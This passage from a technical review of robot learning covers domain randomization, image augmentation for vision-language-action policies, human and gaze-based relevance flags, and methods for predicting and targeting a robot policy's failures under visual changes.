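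In *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019) gave the policy the physical parameters of each environment, so it could in principle learn a different gait for every value instead of one compromise for all of them. They deliberately chose ranges so wide that no policy could succeed in some environments. For example, the Hopper's torso size ranged from −0.1 to 0.2, which includes physically impossible negative sizes.

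Their method, LSDR, learns the ranges during training. It begins with a wide distribution $p(z)$ over the parameters $z$ and adjusts a second distribution $p_\phi(z)$, from which training draws its environments, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\big[J(\pi, z)\,\log p_\phi(z)\big] - \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_\phi\big)$$

$J(\pi,z)$ is the reward that the current policy $\pi$ earns in environment $z$. The first term raises the probability of environments where the policy does well. On its own, it would favour a few easy environments, so the second term penalizes distributions that differ too much from the wide one. $\alpha$ sets the strength of this penalty. In one experiment, the torso sizes narrowed to between 0.0015 and 0.09, close to the sizes at which the researchers could train a successful policy separately.

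Learning the ranges roughly halved the training needed for the Hopper to score above 3,000 on feasible torso sizes. The policy knew the torso size in both cases, so the delay under fixed ranges came from the training data. Mozifian and colleagues believe that the narrower distribution made the updates less noisy. Each update in this experiment used only the worst 10 of 100 attempts, which probably enlarged the difference, because with fixed ranges many of those attempts would have come from robots that could not hop at all. Impossible environments sometimes do less damage. In Tiboni and colleagues' example of a cart on a slope, the policy learned to handle every solvable angle even when training included impossible ones.

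Learned ranges can also exclude too much. LSDR treats impossible environments and those the policy has not yet mastered alike, because both give low rewards. If the real robot is one of the difficult cases, the method may reduce the practice the policy needs most. Vuong and colleagues avoid this by choosing ranges according to the policy's score in the target environment. All five of their repetitions improved on the default ranges, by at least 28% for one robot and 19% for the other. However, their search has to train and test a policy for each candidate set of ranges, and on a real robot each test would take physical trials.

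### Colours that should make no difference

Vinitsky and Mozifian's groups varied physical properties, but varying the background colour can also make a task harder to learn. In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) used Cartpole, a simple simulated task in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The policy saw images of the scene, and the researchers randomized only the background, using an eighth of all possible colours in one condition and half of them in another.

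With the smaller set of background colours, the randomized policy learned more slowly than one trained only on a white background. With the larger set, it also performed worse by the end of training. Its scores varied widely from one background to another, although the right way to balance a pole is the same against all of them. Slaoui and colleagues found that the policy represented the same scene differently depending on the background colour, as if it had learned a separate policy for each background. In a car-racing task with the full range of colours, the randomized policy failed to learn at all.

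Their remedy is a consistency loss. The policy practises only in the original environment, and an additional penalty discourages its internal features from changing when the background does:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{RL}(\theta) + \lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,\big\lVert f_\theta(s) - f_\theta(\phi(s)) \big\rVert^2$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{RL}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, $s$ is an image from the original environment, and $\phi(s)$ is the same image with a new background. The activations of the network's last hidden layer are given by $f_\theta$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the activations are (1.0, 0.4) for a white background and (0.7, 0.8) for a blue one, the squared distance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Training reduces this distance while improving the policy on the white background.

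The loss separates learning to balance the pole from learning to ignore the colour. In Cartpole, for both sets of colours, the policy trained with this loss learned about as fast as the one trained only on white backgrounds, and then scored consistently well across backgrounds. In the racing task, the policy trained with the loss learned to drive and worked on a wide range of backgrounds, and a larger $\lambda$ gave better results on new colours. These were small networks on simple tasks, with ten training runs per method in Cartpole and five in racing.

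Slaoui and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why consistency helps. Let $K$ be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities per unit of change in the image. For two versions of the environment whose images differ by at most $\delta$, the difference in expected total reward is at most

$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}\,K\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step and $\gamma$, a number below 1, is the factor by which each further step reduces the weight of a reward. A lower $K$ guarantees more similar performance across backgrounds. It does not guarantee good performance, since a policy that ignores the image completely has a $K$ of zero.

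For the same reason, a consistency loss is suitable only for changes that leave the correct action the same. If heavy and light objects had to produce identical features in the pushing example, the policy would have to use one force for both, and the error of $w^2/3$ would become permanent. Enforcing consistency across colours would also be a mistake if the user wants the yellow goal specifically. Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, describe a recent method by Yuanfang Peng and co-workers that adds a second penalty to address this. One penalty keeps the policy steady under changes that preserve the task, and the other makes it respond to changes that alter the task, but somebody still has to decide which changes belong in which group.

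### Where the edited images enter training

Grooten and Vanschoren's experiments show that the same edited images can help or ruin a policy, depending on which part of the training system receives them. They took two large pretrained robot models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, and trained them further with reinforcement learning in simulation. This training uses an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. Comparing the actual reward with the critic's prediction shows whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The robot does not need the critic after training.

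The models always acted on clean images. The researchers blended each image with a random photograph, at equal strength, only when they used the recorded attempts to update the networks. They then tested the models on 1,662 simulated tasks with unfamiliar textures, lighting, object layouts, camera positions or image noise. The table gives the average success rate over these five kinds of change.

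| Component that received blended images | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| Critic only | 81.7% | 66.0% |
| Actor only | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| Both | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Before reinforcement learning, π0.5 succeeded in 56.7% of these tests and GR00T in 27.0%, so giving the actor blended images destroyed abilities the models already had.

The collapse probably comes from a mismatch within the update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares the probability the actor now gives a recorded action with the probability it gave when it acted. If the ratio falls outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, PPO limits the incentive to move it further. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.5 given the clean image and has 0.1 given the blended one. The ratio is then 0.2, as if the policy had changed drastically, although its weights are the same. Grooten and Vanschoren's training records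 fit this explanation. With an augmented actor, PPO clipped a larger share of the updates, and the policy changed a lot at each step without earning more reward.

The critic does not choose actions, so blended images do not create this mismatch for it. Training the critic on them can still improve the policy, because a critic that copes with altered images may judge actions more reliably. For π0.5, success rose from 40.7% to 67.8% under image noise and from 45.7% to 55.1% with new camera positions. However, the model trained without augmentation was ahead on both through the middle of training, by as much as 12 points after 200 of the 300 rounds, so a shorter experiment would have favoured it. Training the critic on altered images also requires a second pass through the large network for each update.

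More variation was not better here either. Shifting the images by up to ten pixels, again for the critic alone, raised GR00T's success to 76.0%, but shifting and blending together gave only 69.0%. For π0.5, the combination reached 75.9%, less than blending (81.7%) or shifting (78.9%) alone. Varying the strength of the blend had a milder effect: π0.5 scored 77.0% when the photograph made up a tenth of the image, 81.7% at a half and 76.6% at nine tenths. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact order of the middling results may be due to chance, but the collapse occurred in both models and is far too large to be explained that way.

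Grooten and Vanschoren note that earlier work on small image networks found it best to augment both actor and critic, so their advice may apply only to large models trained with PPO. It also doesn't rule out training the policy itself on edited images under behaviour cloning, where the recorded action is a fixed target and training doesn't compare old and new action probabilities. Tandon and colleagues, for example, used behaviour cloning to get their gains from edited recordings.

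## How accurate human flags are and what a wrong flag does

DFA depends on the user judging a feature correctly. Peng and colleagues tested people's judgement in a pilot with five participants, then in a 20-person study whose accuracy rates they used in their fine-tuning experiments.

### The pilot and the main study

In the pilot, five people each saw five tasks in VIMA, the simulated robot-arm domain, and listed the concepts that mattered for each task without seeing any counterfactual demonstrations. None of them chose the correct set more often than chance.

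Two people listed too many concepts. For "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", only the shapes of the two objects matter, but they added the colours because they were unsure how colour would affect the robot. The other three listed too few. For "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", they listed the goal's colour but not its shape. The goal in front of them was a pan, and they did not imagine a scene where it was something else. If a system varied everything missing from these lists, the first two people would get a robot that still depended on colour, and the other three might get one that put objects on anything blue.

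Participants in the main study had the easier task of identifying what had caused one particular failure. They were 18 to 35 years old, and 10% had worked with machine learning. In four of the 12 failures, the cause was not on the list of concepts (the goal had moved, for example), so the right answer was "none". Participants identified the cause significantly more accurately with counterfactual demonstrations in all three domains (p < .001 in each). The improvement was largest in VIMA, which has by far the most concepts.

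Part of this improvement may come from the order of the questions. Peng and colleagues call the study "between-subject", which normally means different people take part in each condition. But in the procedure they describe, each participant judges a failure, watches the counterfactual and then answers the same questions again. The second answer therefore benefits from a second look at the failure, and no group answered twice without a counterfactual, so the size of that benefit is unknown. The total of 240 responses fits either design, because 20 people judging 12 failures gives 240 if each person answered once per failure or if the researchers counted each pair of answers as one. *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, a 2021 study of explanations for robot failures, partly avoided this problem by showing participants 16 failures without explanations and then 16 different ones with them.

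The counterfactual also makes the cause easier to find, because it shows the same scene with as few changes as possible and participants can often spot the difference. This is useful in practice, but it makes their accuracy depend on the search for the counterfactual. A real user's demonstration may be less accurate than the program's and could lead the search to a misleading edit.

DFA still needs the user to decide whether the feature matters. In some tasks it did. For example, the goal might be "go to the blue object" while the counterfactual showed the robot succeeding with a red one. Participants correctly rejected such counterfactuals 79% of the time. They answered significantly differently when the goal did not depend on the feature, so they were not just approving every proposal.

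The study's design implies that participants made about 80 judgements of this kind, four each, and about 17 were wrong. In DFA, each wrong approval would train the robot to ignore something the user had asked for. Owners know their wishes better than they would know a goal set by researchers, but they may not have thought about the feature before the robot asks.

The number of wrong flags in use depends on how often the robot asks about features that matter. Suppose owners wrongly flag 21% of the relevant features and, for illustration, correctly flag 90% of the irrelevant ones. If half the questions concern relevant features, 100 questions produce 45 correct flags and about 10 wrong ones. If only a tenth do, they produce 81 correct flags and about two wrong ones.

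### Three mistakes about a block and a bowl

How much harm a wrong flag does depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose the instruction is "put the block in the blue bowl", and every block in the training data was red. The owner's block is green, and the robot fails. The owner wants the robot to accept a block of any color but use only the blue bowl.

| Owner's mistake | Examples added to the owner's demonstration | Result |
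|---|---|---|
| Does not flag the block's colour | None | The robot may learn the green block but still fail with a yellow one |
| Flags the table's colour, which had caused no trouble | Copies with different tables | The failure remains, and training spends time on the copies |
| Flags the bowl's colour | Copies with different bowls and the same motion | The robot learns to use bowls of any colour |

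Robustness to other changes does not make up for a missed feature, as in Hattori and colleagues' tomato tests. *Learning to Manipulate Anywhere* (2024) describes a policy that handled new tables, new backgrounds and colourful distractors but failed when the target object changed colour. The paper suggests that the policy had learned to concentrate on the target, which made it more sensitive to the target's colour.

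Wrongly flagging a feature that is safe to vary mainly wastes examples. With VIMA's 81 colours, flagging both the table and the block instead of just one of them raises the number of copies from 81 to 162 if the program varies one feature at a time, or to 6,561 if it makes every combination. DFA's search makes this mistake less likely because it proposes only edits that restore the demonstrated motion.

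The extra variation can also raise or lower performance. Colour jitter, which randomly shifts the colours of an image, slightly improved overall performance in simulated experiments in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024). In the original experiments with the same simulated benchmark, it reduced generalization unless the training data varied very little. In *Learning to Manipulate Anywhere*, augmentation lowered the success rate of a competing method, MV-MWM, from 77.6% to 1.3% on a button task.

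Wrongly flagging the bowl is worse than either of the other mistakes because it trains the robot to do something the owner does not want. DFA would ask about the bowl only if recolouring it made the robot succeed, for example because the bowls in the factory had all been red. The owner might then decide that the bowl's colour doesn't matter and flag it. If the owner later puts a red bowl next to the blue one, the new training examples will not have taught the robot to prefer the blue one.

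### Broad randomization can make the same mistake

Suppose each demonstration shows an arm picking a blue bowl over a red one, with the blue bowl on the left half of the time. A program that recolours everything chooses each bowl's colour at random from four options but keeps the recorded motion. The colours in the edited images no longer indicate which way the arm moved, so a policy trained only on these images picks the blue bowl half of the time.

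If the original images stay in the training data, a test with the familiar blue and red bowls could miss most of the damage. When the originals make up half of the data, a policy that matches the frequencies in the data chooses blue over red 94% of the time. But the originals never show a green bowl, so the same policy is right only half of the time when it must choose between blue and green. A real network might generalize better from the originals than this calculation assumes.

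For this reason, *RoCoDA* (2024), which uses colour jitter to make policies robust to lighting and object colour, rules it out for tasks in which colour matters, such as Stack Three. In reinforcement learning, the effect of randomizing colour depends on the reward function. If the simulator recolours the bowls and rewards the robot for using whichever one is blue, the robot learns the right behaviour. If it rewards the robot for using "bowl 1" whatever its colour, the robot learns to ignore colour.

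Another solution is to change the instruction along with the image. *ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a video-generation model to redraw a whole demonstration with a new appearance and a language model to rewrite the instruction to match, while keeping the recorded actions the same. If the blue bowl turns red, "put the block in the blue bowl" becomes "put the block in the red bowl", so the recorded motion is still correct.

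They tested this on a real arm with 43 demonstrations of putting a red cube on a tray. They redrew each demonstration with a blue cube and changed the colour in the instruction. In the test, a blue cube and a red cube lay on the table together, which had never happened in training, and the instruction named the blue one. The policy trained only on the original demonstrations succeeded in none of 21 trials, while the policy also trained on the redrawn copies succeeded in nine. On the original task, adding the copies lowered success from 14 of 20 trials to 10, though the drop could be due to chance.

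The four tasks on a second robot did not depend on colour, and all 100 demonstrations used black objects. Kim and colleagues redrew each demonstration seven times in different colours. Successes with coloured objects rose from 0 to 19 out of 40 trials, while performance on black objects stayed about the same. The same kind of edit therefore helped both with a task in which colour mattered and with tasks in which it did not, because the instruction always matched the intended scene.

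The method can still create wrong labels because the language model rewrites the instruction from the edited description, not the finished video. If the video model paints the wrong colour, the instruction names a colour that is not there. In a simulated benchmark, the policy trained with redrawn data did worse when the test varied the wording of the instructions. The researchers attribute this to training on rewritten instructions whose wording differed from the test's.

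### Features that matter only sometimes

A yes-or-no flag is too simple for some features. A shadow's position usually has nothing to do with what the owner wants, but it helps show how far an object is from a surface. People use cast shadows this way, as *Stay in Touch! Shape and Shadow Influence Surface Contact in XR Displays* (2022) describes, and a robot can do the same.

*Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by changing how a simulator drew shadows while a robot arm tried to put a spoon on a towel.

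| Shadows | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Hard-edged | 0% |
| Soft | 49% |
| Real world | 42% |

Without shadows, the spoon seemed to float above the table, and the policy misjudged where it was relative to the towel. Hard-edged shadows, which are rare in real rooms, made the policy perform even worse than no shadows. An owner who flags shadows as irrelevant is therefore right about the hard edges, but overlooks that shadows help show contact between the spoon and the towel. Shiny highlights also mattered. The robot always picked up an eggplant, but put it into a pot in 90% of trials when the pot had highlights and in 10% when it did not. These tests altered the scene after training, so they show that this policy relied on shadows and highlights, but a policy trained without them might have learned to use other cues.

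A robot can also rely on a cue that isn't part of the goal. In *On Bringing Robots Home* (2023), a policy learned to put an object on a shelf from demonstrations in which a red book marked the spot. Another policy, trained on the same shelf without the book, kept moving left and never put the object down. An owner who only wants the object on the shelf could reasonably flag the book as irrelevant, but removing it from the images would remove the signal for when to stop.

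Lighting can change how a colour looks when the task depends on that colour. In one *RoboLight* (2026) task, the robot has to stack a red, a green and a blue cube in that order, and a cube can become almost invisible when the light matches its colour. Similarly, if the owner of the blue bowl flags the colour of the light as irrelevant, extreme edits to it could make a white bowl look blue. The colour of the light is irrelevant only while the bowls can still be told apart.

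Relevance can also depend on the rest of the scene. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, give the example of a robot that can move freely over a cold stove but must keep away from a hot one. Their method asks the user to compare two scenes and say in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as its distance from the stove, or whether the two are equal. It then learns an adjusted value $\phi'$ for that feature, which depends on the rest of the scene $s$, using the model

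$$P(s_1 \succ s_2) = \frac{e^{\phi'(s_1)}}{e^{\phi'(s_1)} + e^{\phi'(s_2)}}$$

where the left side is the probability that the user prefers scene 1. If the stove is off, the user calls near and far equal, and training moves the two values together until the probability is 0.5. If the stove is on and the values are 0.9 for far and 0.2 for near, the model expects the user to choose the far position 67% of the time.

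The method produces a reward function, so it does not itself select which images to edit. With simulated users, it needed a tenth as many questions about overall preferences as the baseline methods. In a 12-person study, participants taught the robot different preferences about the same features, so one designer's rules would not have suited all of them.

Users also cannot use DFA's all-or-nothing flags to express a preference for a blue or green bowl but not a red one, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. The later *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to guess the unstated preference behind a change in a person's behaviour and choose the relevant features accordingly. When the model is uncertain, it can query the person.

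### Training a policy to ignore some changes and react to others

DFA's edited copies show the policy what to ignore, but do not show it which changes call for a different action. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, train for both with PAIR-VLA, the two-penalty method that Grooten and Vanschoren describe. (Yuanfang Peng leads this group and Andi Peng led the work on DFA.) PAIR-VLA compares the policy's response to each image $o$ with its responses to two edited versions. In $o_{\text{keep}}$, the program removes distractors and replaces the background, so the correct action stays the same. In $o_{\text{alter}}$, it moves or rotates the target object, so the action may need to change. Training minimizes

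$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(o)\,\|\,\pi(o_{\text{keep}})\big) - \beta \min\Big(c,\; D_{KL}\big(\pi(o)\,\|\,\pi(o_{\text{alter}})\big)\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, $\pi(o)$ is the policy's distribution over actions, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two additions. The first addition penalizes a change in behaviour when only the background changes. The second rewards a change when the target moves, up to a cap $c$ that stops the policy from exaggerating the difference without limit.

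The researchers tested the method on a simulated task, putting an object on a plate. The table gives the success rates of π0.5 under conditions absent from training, averaged over three runs.

| Training | New table texture | New lighting | New target position | More clutter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 63.5% | 28.5% | 56.5% | 36.5% | 46.3% |
| PPO + ignore | 72.9% | 44.6% | 67.9% | 50.0% | 58.9% |
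| PPO + react | 64.0% | 33.5% | 53.3% | 41.1% | 48.0% |
| PPO + both | 80.2% | 51.7% | 69.4% | 50.2% | 62.9% |

Most of the gain came from teaching the policy what to ignore. Teaching it only to react did not help when the target was in a new position, probably because the extra term rewards any change in the action, right or wrong. The policy still has to find the right action through the ordinary reward. Together, the two additions also raised the average for OpenVLA, another large robot model, from 77.9% to 87.0%.

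Yuanfang Peng and colleagues chose which edits belonged in each group themselves and used exact object masks from the simulator. They did not test the effect of putting an edit in the wrong group. For the blue bowl, recolouring the table is a change to ignore and recolouring the bowl is a change that matters. If the owner swapped them, training would discourage the robot from distinguishing the bowls and encourage it to move differently when the table changed colour. A wrong flag in DFA can cause the first problem but not the second, because DFA never trains a policy to react to a feature.

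### Using a person's gaze instead of flags

People look at what they need for a task, so tracking their eyes might reveal what is relevant without having to ask them. Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, found that this works only with some ways of demonstrating. They recorded the gaze of people putting a fork in a cup with their own hands, a hand-held robot gripper, a robot arm they guided directly, or a remote-control system in which a second arm copied the first from a distance.

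For each way of demonstrating, the researchers trained a network to predict where a person would look. They used each network's predictions to augment the same set of robot demonstrations, keeping the image sharp around the predicted point and blending fractal patterns into the rest. The predicted gaze therefore served as a flag marking everything else as irrelevant. The table shows success at picking up the fork and at placing it, in 16 trials per condition.

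| Source of gaze data | Pick, familiar scene | Place, familiar scene | Pick, new distractors | Place, new distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 93.8% | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| Own hands | 75.0% | 100.0% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hand-held gripper | 75.0% | 31.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Guided arm | 37.5% | 62.5% | 31.3% | 50.0% |
| Remote control | 0.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% | 18.8% |

Gaze recorded while people worked with their own hands improved all four results, but gaze recorded during remote control of the robot made all four worse than using no gaze. Remote operators looked more at the robot's gripper, probably because they could not feel where it was. The augmentation then preserved the area around the gripper, whose position the policy already received from the robot's joint sensors, and could obscure the fork or the cup. Ishida and colleagues also suggest that gaze spread over several objects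 is harder to predict.

Gaze data recorded with the hand-held gripper helped with picking but hurt placing, so how well gaze shows what is relevant can vary between parts of the same task. Telling people to look at the fork while picking and at the cup while placing shifted their gaze towards those objects, but the researchers trained these policies only on gaze recorded without that instruction.

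## Choosing what to vary from the policy's own sensitivity

Flags and gaze recordings show what a person considers relevant to the task, but not how the policy reacts to a change. An owner can be certain that the table's colour is irrelevant without knowing whether a new colour would make the robot fail. If the policy already copes with new colours, extra examples of them are wasted. In some methods, people therefore list the factors that might change, and the trained policy's measured sensitivity to each factor is used to decide where to add data.

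### Environments that change the policy's behaviour

Active domain randomization applies this idea inside a simulator. OpenAI's ADR decides how wide each range should be, whereas active domain randomization takes the ranges as given and decides which values within them the policy should practise most. The policy runs in the default environment and in varied ones, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two kinds of run apart. Another learned component proposes the varied environments and receives the reward

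$$r = \log D(\tau)$$

where $D(\tau)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the run $\tau$ came from a varied environment. If the policy behaves just as it does in the default environment, the discriminator can only guess, so $D$ is about 0.5 and the reward about −0.69. If the behaviour is plainly different, $D$ approaches 1 and the reward approaches its maximum of 0.

In one experiment from *Active Domain Randomization*, a simulated spacecraft had to land softly with a main engine whose strength ranged from 8 to 20 (the default was 13). A policy trained on uniformly sampled strengths failed with weak engines. Active domain randomization concentrated on strong engines until the policy could handle them, then moved to weak ones. The final policy did almost as well as one trained only on a hand-picked difficult range. On two small real robot arms, the method matched or beat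 uniform randomization, and its results varied less.

A change in behaviour does not always indicate a weakness that training can fix. When the engine strength was allowed to go down to 6, the method concentrated on engines so weak that a soft landing was almost impossible, and it produced a poor policy. OpenAI's ADR is less prone to this problem because it stops widening a range where the policy fails. *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization* (Raparthy, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) later extended Active Domain Randomization to choose the robot's goals together with its environments.

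### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Active domain randomization needs a simulator that can run every candidate environment. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, start from photographs instead. Their system, RoboART, predicts how much each factor will harm a policy before anyone sets up the changed scene:

1. An image-editing model alters photographs of the robot's starting scene according to a written instruction, such as adding a person near the table. It makes four versions of each photograph, and a second model picks the best one or rejects them all.
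2. The policy's own network turns each edited image into an embedding, the internal list of numbers from which it computes actions.
3. RoboART finds the most similar embeddings among those of ordinary training images and averages the distances to them. The distance between two embeddings is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them.
4. If the average exceeds a threshold, RoboART counts the image as an anomaly. The predicted success rate for a factor is the share of its edited images that are not anomalies.

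The threshold comes from the policy's success rate in ordinary conditions. The policies in the experiments succeeded about 65% of the time, so RoboART sets the threshold at a distance that about 35% of ordinary images exceed. If 90 of 100 edited images then exceed it, the predicted success rate is 10%. This calibration makes the predicted success rate match the measured one in ordinary conditions, but it doesn't ensure that the policy fails on the same images that exceed the threshold. Only trials on a robot can show whether the predictions are accurate.

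Majumdar and colleagues ran more than 500 such trials. They trained two grasping policies with different designs on over 3,000 demonstrations, all with the same lighting and the same pink table surface. They tested both policies at least 20 times under each of twelve conditions: three colours of light, three colours of table, four distracting objects, a person standing close by and a different table height.

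A small change in table height cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while a bystander made little difference, though a person might expect the opposite. RoboART correctly predicted that table height would do much more harm. Across the twelve conditions, the rank correlation between predicted and real success was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other (1 would mean identical rankings). The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 and 19 percentage points.

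The accuracy of the ranking depends on how many neighbours RoboART averages over and how many ordinary images it compares against. Across the settings tested, the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the first policy and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the second. Without hardware trials to check against, a user could not tell which settings gave the best ranking. RoboART also cannot detect a factor that leaves the image unchanged, such as an object's mass.

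RoboART examines only the first image of a run. A later Google DeepMind system, described in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), predicts the whole run. It edits the starting image in a similar way, then uses a video model to generate what the robot's cameras would show as the policy acts. For one policy, it correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would do the least harm, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object the most. The generated videos also helped to explain failures, such as the policy reaching for a more familiar banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl. The predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.86 but were too low, so the system is better at ranking factors than at estimating how often the robot will succeed.

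### Targeted data against equal amounts of untargeted data

For the first of their two policies, Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether RoboART's ranking could guide training. RoboART predicted that the policy would perform worst under blue light, with a blue table and with a different table height. They collected about 100 new demonstrations in each condition, then trained the policy further on a mixture of 80% old data and 20% new. They could include table height, which changes the actions the task requires, because they recorded new actions.

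Success rose to between 2 and 7 times its previous level in the three conditions, and to between 2 and 5 times under the other colours of light and table, for which no data had been collected. These multiples can make modest results sound impressive, since doubling a 10% success rate only brings it to 20%.

The researchers compared the new policy only with the old one. They did not train a baseline on 300 demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions, or on 300 spread evenly over all twelve. The experiment therefore shows that the new data helped, but not that choosing the conditions predicted to be worst made the data more helpful. Success in ordinary conditions also rose, which suggests that some of the gain came simply from more data or training.

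In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) made an equal-budget comparison using a different method. For a pair of factors, such as lighting and table texture, they remove all the demonstrations that vary either one, then add them back in steps. They train a policy at each step and fit a curve to the success rates. Extending the curve predicts how much further demonstrations would help, and the whole budget goes to the pair with the largest predicted gain.

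The table gives success rates averaged over five simulated tasks in which every method received the same number of extra demonstrations. Re-Mix is an earlier method that computes how much weight to give each part of a dataset.

| How the extra demonstrations were chosen | 20 extra | 100 extra |
|---|---|---|
| Factor pair with the largest predicted gain | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| Factor with the lowest success rate | 50.8% | 58.5% |
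| Equal numbers for every factor | 48.1% | 55.4% |
| In proportion to Re-Mix's weights | 45.0% | 47.2% |

Of these methods, choosing the factor with the lowest success rate is closest to what Majumdar and colleagues did, and it beat spreading the data evenly by only about three percentage points. Choosing by predicted gain beat the even spread by 7 and 11.5 points. The factor that causes the most failures is therefore not always the one where more data helps most. Re-Mix did worse than the even spread, so allocating data by a measurement can also hurt performance.

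Targeting helped less when the policy already had more data. The policies in the table started with 150 or 240 demonstrations, depending on the task. When Zha and colleagues doubled the starting set for one peg-insertion task from 150 demonstrations to 300 and then added 20 more, the targeted policy succeeded in 58.4% of trials and the evenly trained one in 64.2%.

The curves also take a lot of work to produce. The researchers had to train about a dozen policies to compare five factors, and on a real robot each policy needs its own trials. They therefore tried replacing success rates with the similarity of embeddings, much as in RoboART. With 20 extra demonstrations, this version did better than the even spread in all three simulated tasks they report. With 100, it did better in two and worse in the third, where it scored 73.4% against 78.5% for the even spread.

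### Measuring the change in the action

An image can be unfamiliar to a network without affecting what the robot does. *It's Not Just More Demos* (D'urso, Roy and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how much the policy's action changes. Its method, counterfactual nuisance behaviour cloning (CFNBC), starts from a policy that already works in ordinary scenes. A simulator redraws moments from the policy's demonstrations with changes such as a different table colour or shadow, but leaves the robot and the task objects in place. The correct action is the same in both versions, so the policy's output should be too.

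Any difference between the two outputs is called action drift. For a sampled stretch $i$ of a demonstration, covering the time steps $\mathcal{T}_i$, it is

$$d_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_i|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}_i}\big\lVert N(a^{n}_{i,t}) - N(a^{c}_{i,t})\big\rVert_2$$

where $a^{c}_{i,t}$ is the policy's action for the original ("clean") image and $a^{n}_{i,t}$ its action for the altered one. The function $N$ rescales each component of the action, so that a joint with a large range of movement does not dominate the result. Suppose an action has two components, and the rescaled outputs at one time step are (0.2, −0.5) for the clean image and (0.5, −0.1) for the altered one. The differences are 0.3 and 0.4, so the distance is 0.5. If the distance at the only other time step is 0.1, the drift is 0.3.

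DFA looks for an edit that brings the policy's actions back to the user's, while CFNBC looks for edits that make them drift from the policy's normal actions. CFNBC needs no new demonstration or trial runs, but this drift doesn't measure error. The policy's action may be wrong for both the original and edited images, and a large drift may only be a switch between two good ways to do the task. A small drift can also build up into a failure over many steps. Drift still predicted failure well in D'urso and colleagues' two simulated tasks, where its rank correlation with the failure rate across the altered conditions was 0.88 and 0.95.

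Measuring each policy's sensitivity separately is more useful when policies differ more in their weaknesses. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested fourteen robot policies against eight kinds of change and found that they mostly struggled with the same ones. The rank correlation between pairs of policies averaged 0.80 but ranged from 0.29 to 1.00. Moving the target object or its destination caused the largest loss for eleven of the policies, but Fast-WAM lost the most from sensor noise, which cut its success rate from 43.4% to 0.3%. Results from other policies are therefore a reasonable first guess at a policy's weaknesses, but they can miss its worst one.

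#### Selecting varied responses

The simplest way to use drift would be to train on the examples where it is highest, but many of those may show the same mistake. CFNBC therefore also records how the action changed, using the mean, spread and largest size of the change in each component. It then looks for the set $S$ of at most $K$ examples with the highest coverage, defined as

$$\text{coverage}(S) = \sum_{p\in P} w_p\;\max_{q\in S}\;\mathrm{sim}(p,q)$$

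where $P$ is the pool of candidates and $\mathrm{sim}(p,q)$ measures how similarly the action changed in candidates $p$ and $q$, up to a maximum of 1. The weight $w_p$ can be the same for every candidate or increase with its drift. The sum is large when every important kind of response in the pool has a close match in the selected set.

Suppose that examples 1 and 2 both make the arm swing left, with drifts of 1.0 and 0.9, and that example 3 makes the gripper close early, with a drift of 0.6. Let the similarity be 0.9 between the first two and 0.1 between either of them and the third, and let the weights equal the drifts. With a budget of two, choosing by drift alone would select examples 1 and 2, which score 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.06 = 1.96. Examples 1 and 3 score 1.0 + 0.81 + 0.6 = 2.41, so this pair ranks higher under CFNBC, and the training data cover both mistakes. In practice, CFNBC builds the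 set one example at a time, adding the one that most improves coverage, with some extra weight on high drift.

The recorded actions serve as training labels for the selected images. Fine-tuning minimizes the ordinary behaviour-cloning loss on the clean demonstrations plus 0.5 times the same loss on the selected images. In preliminary runs, a much larger weight on the selected images tended to make the policy worse in ordinary scenes.

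#### Twenty selected examples against 500 random ones

D'urso and colleagues tested CFNBC on two simulated tasks. In cube transfer, one robot arm picks up a cube and hands it to another. In cube stacking, a single arm puts a green cube on a yellow one. The policies learned from 50 and 200 clean demonstrations, respectively, and succeeded in 96% and 90% of ordinary trials.

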